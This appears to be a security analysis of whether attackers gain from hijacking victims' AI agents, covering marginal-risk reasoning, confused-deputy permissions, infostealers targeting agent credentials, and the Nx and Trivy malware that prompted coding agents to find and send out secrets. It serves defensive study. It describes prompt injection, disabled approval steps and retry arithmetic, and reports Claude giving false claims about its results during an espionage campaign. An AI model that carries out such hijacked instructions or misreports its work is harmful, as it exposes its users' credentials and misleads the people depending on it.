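Researchers have proposed a similar comparison with a baseline in AI policy. In early 2024, governments were debating whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate should concern marginal risk, the extra risk to society beyond what closed models or older technology already create. A model that gives dangerous information adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

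Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from computer security. It has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that these six studies were not necessarily wrong, but they were insufficient to show an increased risk.

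They also judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with open models. This assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The judgement concerned the models of early 2024 and is little evidence about today's, but the same method can be applied to new evidence.

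Applied to hijacking, the first four steps largely repeat the comparison of p(H) with p(B). The fifth adds something because a company can restrict its own agent but can't make an intruder's outside model less capable. For example, it can take away the agent's access to payments or require a person to approve each payment. A large uplift may therefore be easy to remove if it comes from authority the agent never needed.

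Marginal risk can also mislead policymakers because it doesn't measure the total risk. If ten companies each release an equally dangerous model, the last can correctly argue that its own model adds almost nothing, even though the ten together have greatly increased the risk. Similarly, a hijacked agent may add little for an attacker who has an outside model, even though AI as a whole has made the intrusion much easier.

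### How AI companies define dangerous cyber capability

In their safety frameworks, AI companies name capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds cover either significant help to people with little expertise or attacks that AI can carry out from start to finish on its own. The companies haven't agreed on what counts as "significant", and most leave out the benefit to highly skilled attackers.

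OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then unreleased.

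Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the models its DeepMind laboratory develops, explicitly uses uplift to define its cyber threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, however, it may also consider what other public models can do, a comparison that changes as those models change.

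In January 2026, Anthropic's framework still described a cyber capability, the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a state law. The main policy does address the weakness of marginal arguments by requiring both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models to justify going ahead.

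These definitions can cover an attacker who uses someone else's agent, but none singles out that case. Google defines misuse as threat actors using the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" to cause harm, and the model inside a victim's agent is a deployed model. OpenAI's two levels describe what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk by lower barriers for malicious actors and greater potential impact, regardless of who owns the account.

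The thresholds don't measure what a model has permission to do, though. A company could let a weak model pay suppliers, and an intruder who hijacked it could steal a great deal even though the model was far below every threshold. The developer couldn't detect this risk by testing the model, because the permission is part of one customer's setup. The thresholds are also set at severe scale, and a theft that ruins one firm may fall far below that.

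Some safeguards also work less well against a hijacker than against an ordinary customer. Google lists user verification and account moderation as possible measures. Both can stop a criminal from opening an account, but a hijacker uses a genuine customer's account. The developer would instead have to notice that the requests had changed, and the victim would have to limit what the agent may do.

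## When the agent may do things the attacker may not

Hijacking an agent can give an attacker something new if the agent has permissions that the attacker's foothold lacks. Programs had this problem long before AI agents existed, and its standard name, the confused deputy, comes from a 1988 paper.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used. To let it save these statistics, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

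One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with the notes.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could check for the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each request, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.

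Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. He prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

Chen's removal test gives a different result for the compiler than for the Windows function, because without the compiler the customer can't damage the billing file.

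### The same problem in AI agents

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or program and a resource it may access. An agent acting for a user becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can open the database because it also performs administrative tasks. If it answers, it uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. An intruder on the employee's account could get the salaries the same way. The agent could therefore do something the intruder could not do alone, unless the intruder already had a copied key that opened the database.

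*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences between agents and programs like Hardy's compiler. An agent's decisions depend on the wording of its input and can vary between runs. Its authority may pass through a chain of people, agents and services. The harmful request usually arrives inside a document or email. This last difference matters less when an intruder can instruct the agent directly.

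How authority passes from the user through a chain of agents matters more. In the paper's example, a user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains a request for payment, which the agent forwards to a second agent that handles finance, leaving out the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling, but not whether the user authorised the payment.

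*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this kind of failure with a search agent that had no control over a household's locks. The agent messaged the other agents in the system, and the one in charge of the locks opened the front door. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such failures partly to training, since developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. This helps an intruder using a real employee's account, because the intruder's instructions appear to come from that employee.

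### Three footholds

Whether an agent adds authority depends on where the intruder starts.

| Foothold | What the agent could add | Could the attacker get it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the user's account | Access to online services, but no new authority over the user's own files | Yes for the files. For the services, usually yes if the keys are on the machine and work elsewhere |
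| A restricted process on the same machine | The user's files, programs and connected services | No, unless the attacker first escapes the restriction |
| An online work account with an assistant attached | Usually no new authority, but more if the assistant has permissions of its own | Usually yes, by opening the same files and messages |

The argument that hijacking the agent adds nothing works best for the first foothold. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that agents such as OpenClaw run with the full privileges of the user who starts them. The intruder already has those privileges, so the agent can only add authority from elsewhere, for example if it logs in to an online service with a key that isn't on the machine, or if an administrator has set it up to run under a more powerful account.

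A restricted process is a program that the operating system blocks from most of the user's files, such as the part of a browser that displays web pages. An attacker who controls only that process can do much less than the user. If the process can give instructions to an agent that runs with the user's full rights, the attacker gains the rights that the process lacked. Chromium's rule about attackers who already run as the user doesn't cover this case, because this attacker started without the user's full rights.

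But the attacker needs a way to reach the agent. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines programs that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The protocol doesn't require such a program to check who is calling it. One program the researchers tested would run commands with its own rights for any program that could contact it. The tool program was the confused deputy, and an attacker could have used it without involving the language model. A restriction that also blocks contact with the agent and its tools would remove this gain.

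With the third foothold, the attacker has signed in to someone's online work account but may not control any of the victim's machines. Workplace assistants usually act with the permissions of whoever has signed in. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) says that Microsoft 365 Copilot respects permissions as the organisation has set them, and that the real weakness is that many employees can open far more than they need. This diagnosis suits Varonis' business, which sells software that reduces those permissions. It also implies that the attacker could open the same documents without Copilot.

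### When a stolen key is enough

An intruder who already controls the user's account is most likely to gain extra authority through the services the agent is connected to. An agent may have access to a company's mail, code, customer records or payments, and each connection needs a credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes manipulating an agent into misusing its authority from copying its credential and using it elsewhere. If copying works, the attacker has little reason to manipulate the agent, which might refuse or make mistakes.

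Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* describes a case in which attackers used copied credentials in this way. They took valid tokens belonging to a connection between the sales platform Salesloft Drift and the customer database Salesforce. The tokens' permissions let them into customers' Salesforce data without needing a language model, and the activity looked like ordinary automation. One affected organisation then discovered nearly 100 other outside services connected to its Salesforce system, many of them unused, unmonitored or belonging to former employees.

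The same can apply to AI services. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' investigation team Unit 42, describes an intrusion in which the attacker used stolen cloud keys to run AI models at the victim's expense. Unit 42 says this can also hide an attacker's traffic among the company's normal use of AI. But the attacker had brought their own agents and gained computing power from the victim, not an agent's authority.

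Rubín points out in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that some connections use short-lived credentials, storage protected by the operating system, or a login step that a person has to complete. Any of these can stop an attacker from reusing a copied key, but even then the attacker doesn't always need the agent.

If a key expires after an hour, malware that copies it at a random moment and leaves has half an hour on average to use it. An intruder who stays on the machine may be able to copy the next key too. Some services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that its holder can exchange for new keys, and stealing it could extend the intruder's access. Short key lifetimes are therefore more effective against an attacker who copies files and leaves than against one who keeps control of the account.

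Protected storage has a similar weakness. Rubín warns that encryption may not help if the application unlocks the data for any program running as the user. Encryption would help more if only the agent could retrieve the key. An intruder may be unable to repeat an interactive login that requires the user's phone, but Rubín notes that such checks may not prevent the use of a stolen session.

An intruder can reach a service only through the running agent if the agent can use a credential for that service and the intruder can't get that credential or an equivalent one. This could happen when a company's server holds the key and makes each request itself, as with the GitHub logins that Anthropic keeps for Claude Code in its cloud. It could also happen when a service only accepts requests from the agent's own account. Even then, the user may have another login for the same service, which the intruder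 could use instead.

An attacker can also steal access to the agent itself. In August 2026, Abdullahi's *Anthropic Warning* reported that malware was stealing logged-in Claude browser sessions, which let attackers use victims' paid accounts and use up their allowances. If such an account also has permission to use other services, a stolen session might let an attacker hijack the agent from another machine and use those services through it, without obtaining their keys.

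### Malware that collects agents' data

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, login sessions and other valuable data from a machine and sends them to the attacker. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock disclosed that an infostealer had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. Its chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have been able to buy since 2018.

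According to Hudson Rock, the malware collected the OpenClaw agent's data while sweeping the machine for files and folders likely to contain secrets. It had no special feature for OpenClaw. It took a token for connecting to the agent, a private cryptographic key that identified the user's device, and files containing the agent's instructions and memory. Hudson Rock expected the memory files to include daily logs, private messages and calendar entries.

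The stolen token could let an attacker operate the agent remotely if the victim's machine accepted connections from the internet. Another security company, SecurityScorecard, had found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed in this way. It warned that an attacker needs only one exposed service that "already has authority to act". Hudson Rock's account shows that the theft happened, but not that the attacker used the token or the agent. Its prediction of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity came from its own AI system's assessment of the files.

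Hudson Rock also predicted that criminals would write features specifically for agent data, and later in 2026 they did. Rubín, who leads a threat research team at Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, found several infostealers whose lists of files to collect included data from AI programming tools such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. The data fell into two groups:

- access, including tokens for AI accounts and the credentials that agents use to reach other services;
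- context, including requests, conversations, account details and traces of the user's projects.

Over three months, Gen's Windows security software detected two of these infostealers, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of its users. A detection doesn't mean that the theft succeeded, and some users may appear in both counts. In 30 days, Gen also saw more than 5,000 samples of a third infostealer, which it called CallbackBeaver. Criminals often produce many versions of the same program, so the number of samples is a poor guide to the number of victims. The figure of more than 3.3 million users with infostealer detections in the first half of 2026 covers every kind of infostealer, including those that ignore agents.

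Krejsa and Rubín, in *Warden Stealer*, later identified CallbackBeaver as a product that criminals had been advertising on underground forums since August 2026. The original advertisement didn't mention AI agents, and some customers seem to have added agents to the collection list themselves. On 29 September its makers announced that stealing tokens from AI coding agents was an official feature. A little over two weeks later, Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reported Symantec's warning that another infostealer could take keys and tokens from several coding assistants.

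Rubín says these findings "do not point to a new way of compromising the device" or to a flaw in an AI model or agent. The malware is already running when it copies the files. But agents now gather valuable data in predictable places, and criminals can often add a new agent to their collection list without rebuilding the malware.

Programmers use agents to review code, investigate faults and summarise internal documents, so an agent's stored conversations may name servers, describe security tools and reveal which problems the company hasn't fixed. Some users also paste passwords into them. Rubín says a transcript may give an attacker information that would otherwise take days to collect. Rubín adds that a stolen browser cookie can let an attacker into an account, but an agent's files may also show whose account it is and what it gives access to.

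An attacker can read stored conversations without hijacking the agent, and these may show which services the agent can use, and so whether hijacking it is worth the effort. An attacker who learns that the agent regularly approves invoices has more reason to hijack it than one who finds only questions about spreadsheets.

### Tests of workplace assistants

Most of what a workplace assistant can find is also open to an attacker who has taken over the user's account, but a red team at the security company Pen Test Partners found an exception, described in *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025). Working from an employee's account, the team used the AI assistant in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing a company's documents, to find passwords, old security reports and the names of internal servers.

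In one organisation, they found a file that appeared to contain passwords, next to an encrypted spreadsheet of very sensitive information. SharePoint blocked every way they had of opening or downloading the file, but the assistant returned its contents. The passwords in it opened the spreadsheet.

The file's permissions make this case harder to classify than the salary example. The account was supposed to be able to view the file but not download it, and in practice it couldn't do either. The assistant therefore gave the testers information that the account was allowed to see but couldn't open. They could also copy the text of its answer, which got around the ban on downloading. Barradell-Johns was still investigating the cause when the report appeared.

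Office 365 IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) disputes that the report revealed any new weakness. It says Copilot can only reach data available to the account, though it concedes that an attacker can find that data much faster. It suggests that a policy against downloading had blocked the file, and that Microsoft's search system had indexed passwords inside a weakly protected spreadsheet. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second doesn't fit Barradell-Johns's account, in which the passwords were in a separate file beside the encrypted spreadsheet. Whatever the explanation, the testers could read the file through Copilot and had found no other way to read it.

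A finding by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, is closer to Hardy's compiler. Google Cloud reports that an attack through a chatbot gained unauthorised access to cloud resources. The attack used server-side request forgery, an older type of flaw in which an attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker couldn't make directly. Because the chatbot was connected to the server, the attacker could use the server's authority. Google Cloud presents this as an example of how an ordinary software flaw can have worse consequences in a system that uses AI.

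Palo Alto Networks also describes a real case in which an insider used their company's AI assistant to prepare an attack. The assistant helped the insider research internal systems, write a program to overload them and fix the program's errors. According to the investigators, this made up for skills the insider lacked. They don't say that it gave the insider any new permissions.

### Do agents reach further than older tools?

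The three footholds help to test a claim by CrowdStrike's Zeki Turedi that agents reach further than PowerShell. Turedi told ITPro that an agent "theoretically can touch every single part" of an organisation's technology. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this view. In March 2026 it announced new products for finding and monitoring agents, and warned in the same announcement that agents' high permissions and light supervision made them attractive to intruders.

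The claim is mostly wrong about the machine itself when an intruder fully controls the user's account. An agent with only its user's privileges can reach every part of the organisation only if the user can. PowerShell can also reach online services if it has the right keys. The agent can reach further than the intruder only where it has a connection that the intruder can't copy or otherwise use.

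The claim is much stronger when the attacker controls only a restricted process, because an agent with the user's full rights can do more than the attacker can. If the attacker controls an online work account, the strength of the claim depends on whether the assistant uses the signed-in person's permissions or its own. A company that gives one agent access to its finance system, customer records and every employee's mail has created the danger Turedi describes, even if most agents have no such access.

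CrowdStrike's figures don't show how common that danger is. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, but those attackers were after login details and cryptocurrency, which ordinary malware on a user's account can also steal. Mandiant's investigators also found attackers abusing AI inside compromised organisations in 2025, but Google Cloud reports that basic human and organisational failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions.

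## What happened when malware called on its victims' own agents

Even an agent with no extra permissions might help an intruder by finding passwords and keys that ordinary malware would miss. In August 2025 an attacker tried this on hundreds of programmers' machines. The malware published what it stole, so researchers could count the results.

### The attack on Nx users

Nx is a set of tools for building and testing large software projects, with millions of downloads a week. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a supply-chain attack on Nx users, in which the attacker tampered with software they already trusted. The attacker stole a token for publishing Nx on npm, the main online library of JavaScript code, and used it to release versions that contained malware. The malware ran when a programmer installed or updated Nx, so it had host access from the start.

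Ordinary code in the malware took GitHub and npm tokens, as well as environment variables, which are settings that programs read at startup and often include passwords. The malware also looked for three AI agents, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, and told any it found to list files likely to contain secrets such as passwords and keys. The agent's only task was to write the list, and ordinary code copied the files.

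The malware created a public repository (a shared project folder) in the victim's GitHub account and put everything it stole there. More than 1,700 users lost secrets this way before GitHub took the repositories down. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after the takedown.

Attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), by GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, counted 10,767 of these repositories, while Wiz counted over 6,700. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 still worked. This second wave of losses was much larger than the first, and the ordinary code had stolen the tokens without an agent's help.

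### Where the agents failed

About half of the victims in Wiz's data had at least one of the three agents installed. Most of those had Claude, while roughly 15% of victims had Gemini and 5% had Q. Some of the installed agents could not do the task because the owner's account had run out of credit, the login failed, or the agent still needed its owner's approval.

Almost a quarter of the Claude interactions ended in a refusal. Wiz saw similar behaviour in Q, which runs on Claude models. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its interactions failed because its default settings kept it inside its working folder. In many other cases, with all three agents, the search covered only Nx's own folder and the malware stole the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

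Wiz reports that the AI route succeeded in under a quarter of cases, but does not specify whether "cases" means all victims or only those with an agent. Half the victims had no agent, so success on just under a quarter of all victims would mean success on nearly half of those with an agent.

GitGuardian found an agent on 33% of the compromised systems. Of the 366 systems where the malware called on an agent, 95 (26%) produced the list of files. A list could contain nothing useful, so 26% is an upper limit on the share of agents that found a secret.

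GitGuardian attributes much of the failure to refusals, but judging by Wiz's figures, they probably caused fewer than half of the failures. If a quarter of the 366 systems refused, that would explain about 92 of the 271 failures. The rest would have come from broken logins, folder limits and poor searches. AI companies have commercial reasons to fix some of these problems, since customers will complain if their agent can't find a file.

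### Comparing the agents with the ordinary code

More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the first wave. Wiz also examined over 20,000 files that the malware had taken using the agents' lists and found fewer than 100 valid secrets in them. The agents' lists therefore appear to account for less than 5% of the leaked secrets.

The two numbers come from different groups of people, though. The 20,000 files belonged to 225 users, while the 2,000 secrets came from a much larger group. The agents found fewer than 0.45 valid secrets per person. The ordinary code found about 1.2 per person if its secrets came from all 1,700 users, and more if they came from fewer. It therefore did at least two and a half times as well per person, a clear lead but far less than twentyfold.

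The way victims were counted also favours the ordinary code. The malware could publish what it stole only if it could use the victim's GitHub access, so the count leaves out machines where it ran but couldn't publish anything. Every counted victim had therefore lost at least a GitHub token, and these tokens could make up half or more of the 2,000 secrets.

It is also unclear how many of the secrets worked. Wiz calls its 2,000 secrets verified, but GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets and found that only about half were valid when it checked. These counts also don't measure how valuable the secrets were. Most of the valid ones in the agents' files were for AI services and cloud platforms, and a single powerful cloud key could be worth more to an attacker than dozens of other secrets. The attacker had also been looking for cryptocurrency, but Wiz had seen no successful theft of it.

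Even a perfect count of the secrets the agents found wouldn't show how much they helped the attacker, because nobody observed what an ordinary file search would have found on the same machines. That search is the right baseline because the malware mostly asked the agents to find files by name and type, which a short script can do. Suppose the agents found 90 valid secrets. The attacker gained 30 by using them if a script would have found 60, but lost 30 if it would have found 120. The published figures are compatible with either result.

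The attacker may have had other reasons for using agents. Wiz suggests that AI makes malware more flexible and unfamiliar, which may help it avoid detection, but also less consistent because more conditions have to be right. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) argues that an agent can use its training and the machine's context to decide where to look. That could be an advantage over a fixed script, but this attack tested it poorly because the instructions already specified the kinds of file to find.

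### From one stolen token to a company's cloud

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed QUIETVAULT among new malware that used AI. The tracker describes it as stealing GitHub and npm tokens and using AI tools on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. It marks the malware as "observed in operations" but gives no success rate. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) confirms that QUIETVAULT is the malware from the Nx attack.

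Google Cloud also describes one victim's case. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, which updated itself and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and published it. Two days later, intruders were using the company's GitHub account to look for more credentials, and they found those of an automated account with access to the company's cloud systems. That account had more permissions than it needed, so the intruders could use it to make themselves administrators. They had full control within 72 hours of the first infection. They copied stored files, shut down servers and databases that the business was using, and made the company's internal repositories public.

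How much the AI agent contributed is less certain. According to the report's main text, the malware used the agent to "attempt" a search of the machine, but according to a diagram in the same report, AI helped identify files of interest when the malware obtained the keys. Mandiant, whose staff investigated the breach, also cites QUIETVAULT as an example of attackers relying on AI tools inside compromised systems. But the intrusion depended on the GitHub token, which the malware's ordinary code was built to take directly. Nothing in the account suggests that the intruders would have failed without the employee's agent.

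### A replay on one machine

The attacker released 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages in about two hours, changing the instructions to the agents along the way. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined 11 of these releases for the security company Safety and found four different sets of instructions. He then ran each set with Claude and Gemini on an isolated Mac. These are the success rates in his summary:

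| Instructions | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0% | 100% |
| Second set | 100% | 50% |
| Third set | 20% | 0% |
| Fourth set | 50% | 50% |

The results varied with both the model and the instructions. Claude always refused the first set of instructions, while Gemini always carried it out. Results could also vary between runs of the same agent. Gemini found no files the first time it ran the second set and about 408,000 the next time.

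The percentages are rough because McCarty used one computer and ran each combination only a few times. For example, he describes two successes in five runs for Gemini with the fourth set but reports 50%. The test folder was also empty, so an agent that searched only that folder found nothing. As McCarty points out, many victims used Nx inside a code editor, where a search of the current project might well have found passwords.

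Success in this test meant producing a list of files, and a long list isn't necessarily useful. Claude listed 181,071 files in one run with the second set and 89 with the fourth. McCarty describes them as files that might contain credentials, but the searches also picked up many ordinary text files. Someone would still have to open all 181,071 files, or have a program do it, to find the ones that mattered, so a list that long gives an attacker little advantage over copying every text file on the disk.

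McCarty's account of the refusals also conflicts with Wiz's. Wiz links refusals to a change the attacker made to the instructions during the attack, but in McCarty's test Claude refused the original instructions and carried out the changed ones. Anthropic may have updated the model in the weeks between the attack and the test, or the difference may come from the victims' settings or from chance. Wiz had evidence from many real machines, so its overall refusal rate is the better guide to how often agents refused, but neither source reliably shows why they did.

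McCarty concludes that the attacker had done little testing and was in effect experimenting on the victims. Some of the failures in the Nx attack were therefore the attacker's fault, and an attacker who had first tried the instructions on each agent would probably have done better.

### The tampered Trivy extension

In February 2026 an attacker gave the victims' agents a much larger role in the attack. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the attacker broke into the development system of Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that looks for security flaws. The attacker stole the credentials for publishing Trivy's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The attacker posed as an autonomous AI agent, but Cohen, who works for Pillar Security, thinks it was a person using an AI model to carry out the work.

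*Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, by van der Zee and Burckhardt of the security company Socket, reports that two versions of the extension contained code missing from Trivy's public source. The added code started AI agents on the programmer's machine, with few or no approval steps, and prompted them to inspect the system. According to Cohen, it tried to start Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro each time the programmer opened a project.

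In the Nx attack, the agents only listed files, and ordinary code stole tokens whether or not the agents complied. The Trivy extension told the agents to gather the secrets and send them out as well, so the attacker needed very little malicious code, but the theft depended on an agent complying with the request and completing every step.

Nobody has published a success rate. The first version of the malware told the agents to send data through whatever channels they could find, which would leave no single public trace. The second told them to create a GitHub repository with a particular name in the victim's account, and Cohen found no public repository with that name. He suggests that nobody installed the second version or that the data left by another route. The agents refusing would explain the missing repositories just as well. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's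 vulnerability database, describes the first version as "designed to" use an agent to steal information, which states its purpose, not its results.

The extension also had little time to work. HEAL Security reports that both versions disappeared from OpenVSX, the online store that carried them, on 28 February, the same day Cohen gives for the break-in at Trivy.

Agents refused requests in the Nx attack even though the malware had tried to turn off their approval steps. Cohen therefore goes too far in arguing that coding agents running without approval steps do not judge whether a request is legitimate and simply "execute it". Cohen's own article contains another counterexample. Later in the same campaign, the attacker tried to take over a Claude Code agent that reviewed proposed changes to a software project, by replacing the project's instructions to the agent. The agent identified the attack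 within 82 seconds and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried a subtler version, and the agent refused that too.

### Malware that used agents for other purposes

Later malware has often involved AI agents without relying on them to search for secrets. In April 2026, attackers tampered with the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. GitGuardian (2026) found that the malware checked whether any of six coding agents would answer a harmless message. If one replied, the malware added a long anti-AI manifesto to the user's settings files. GitGuardian does not describe the agent searching for files, and the malware had other code for stealing credentials.

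Another attack in 2026 came closer to the Nx method. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, malware installed a false tool and registered it with several AI assistants as a trusted one. The tool contained instructions for the assistants to read credentials and hand them over. The same malware used ordinary code to collect keys for nine AI providers. The article includes no success rate for the false tool, so it is unclear whether the tool obtained anything the ordinary code did not.

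Some self-spreading malware uses only the software around the model. Tenable's *AI coding assistant agent harness attacks* describes worms that alter an agent's startup settings so that the malware runs again whenever the programmer opens the agent. The model never receives a request, so it can't refuse one. The malware in Coker's report also sends the model no requests. It copies coding assistants' keys but doesn't use the assistants themselves. These designs can't draw on the model's judgement, but they work the same way every time.

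### What a failure costs the attacker

In the Nx attack, the attacker lost very little when an agent refused. The malware's ordinary code still took the GitHub token, the victim paid for the model, and the malware ran on so many machines that a few successes could be worthwhile. Okta likewise describes agents as unpredictable but "reliable enough at scale". At GitGuardian's rate of 26%, the attacker got one list of files for about every four agents the malware called on.

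An intruder inside a single company can't make up for a failure with successes on hundreds of other victims. At a 26% success rate, the agent would fail to produce a list about three times in four, and the intruder would then need a script anyway. Trying the agent first would only make sense if it might find something the script would miss.

Trying again may help the attacker, depending on why the agent failed. Claude carried out McCarty's third set of instructions in two runs out of ten. If each run had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But retrying doesn't help when the agent always refuses, as Claude did with the first set. Each attempt takes time and may leave a record that the victim or the AI company can find.

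An agent's refusal can do the attacker more harm when somebody sees it. The reviewing agent in the Trivy campaign posted its warning where the project's developers could read it. But the Trivy extension ran the agents in the background and discarded their output, so a programmer whose agent refused might never have known.

### Do the 2025 failure rates still apply?

AI agents have improved a great deal since August 2025, and they may have become better both at doing the task and at refusing it. These changes affect the attacker in opposite ways. Let r be the chance that an agent refuses and d the chance that it completes the task if it doesn't refuse. The attacker's chance of success is then

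s = (1 − r) × d

GitGuardian's figures put the attacker's success rate at about 26%. If the agents refused 25% of requests, as Wiz's figures for Claude suggest, they completed about 35% of the tasks they accepted. With a newer agent that completes 90% of the tasks it accepts, the attacker's success rate would rise to about 68% if the agent still refused 25% of requests, but fall to 9% if it refused 90%. The agent would have to refuse about 71% of requests to keep the success rate at 26%.

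The 90% figure is hypothetical and may be too high for a hijacked agent. A better model can search more sensibly and recover from errors, but it can't pay an overdue bill or log in to an expired account. It also can't read outside its folder if the owner has set a limit that the software enforces.

Some evidence suggests that newer agents do complete this kind of work. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal who used a group of agents to take thousands of credentials in under six hours. Both attackers used their own agents, though, so these cases don't show how often a hijacked agent would agree or succeed.

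The evidence for better refusals is weaker. The clearest case is the Claude Code reviewer that refused both attempts in the Trivy campaign. An agent that refused only a quarter of such requests would refuse two in a row about one time in 16, so the result suggests a higher rate but doesn't establish one. The case also differs from a hijacking on the user's own machine, because the attacker was an outsider who had changed a project's instructions, and the agent could compare them with its real job. Instructions from the user's own account would be harder to recognise as a deception.

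A high refusal rate protects a machine less if it has several agents, because the attacker needs only one to comply. If two agents each independently refused 80% of the time, at least one would comply in 36% of cases. About 15% of the Nx victims had two or more of the three agents that the malware looked for. By February 2026, the Trivy extension tried five agents.

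## Whether less skill is needed

An agent that complies most helps an intruder who couldn't do the work alone. The work takes skill in deciding what to do next, doing it, and judging whether it worked. For example, an intruder who finds a password in an old file has to realise that it might open the company's file server, log in correctly, and then tell whether the folders there hold real customer records or an abandoned test copy.

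Beginners have long used ready-made scripts to carry out steps they don't understand, but they still had to choose which steps to take. An agent can choose the steps and carry them out, because language models contain a great deal of information about how networks are structured and can write and run their own commands. It can also do some of the checking, such as reading an error message and trying again. But agents sometimes report that a step succeeded when it didn't, and a beginner would have trouble noticing.

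In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described attackers who had Claude carry out intrusions with little human oversight. Claude made false claims about its results, so the attackers had to check its work carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors could set back a beginner more than an experienced spy, because a beginner might not recognise that a password is worthless and might plan the rest of the intrusion around it.

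### Trials with people

In the randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices seemed to gain more from AI than people with a technical background, though most of the trial's results were not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three attacks, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical group's by 5. Counting only participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. This is the pattern to expect if AI makes up for missing skill, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish it.

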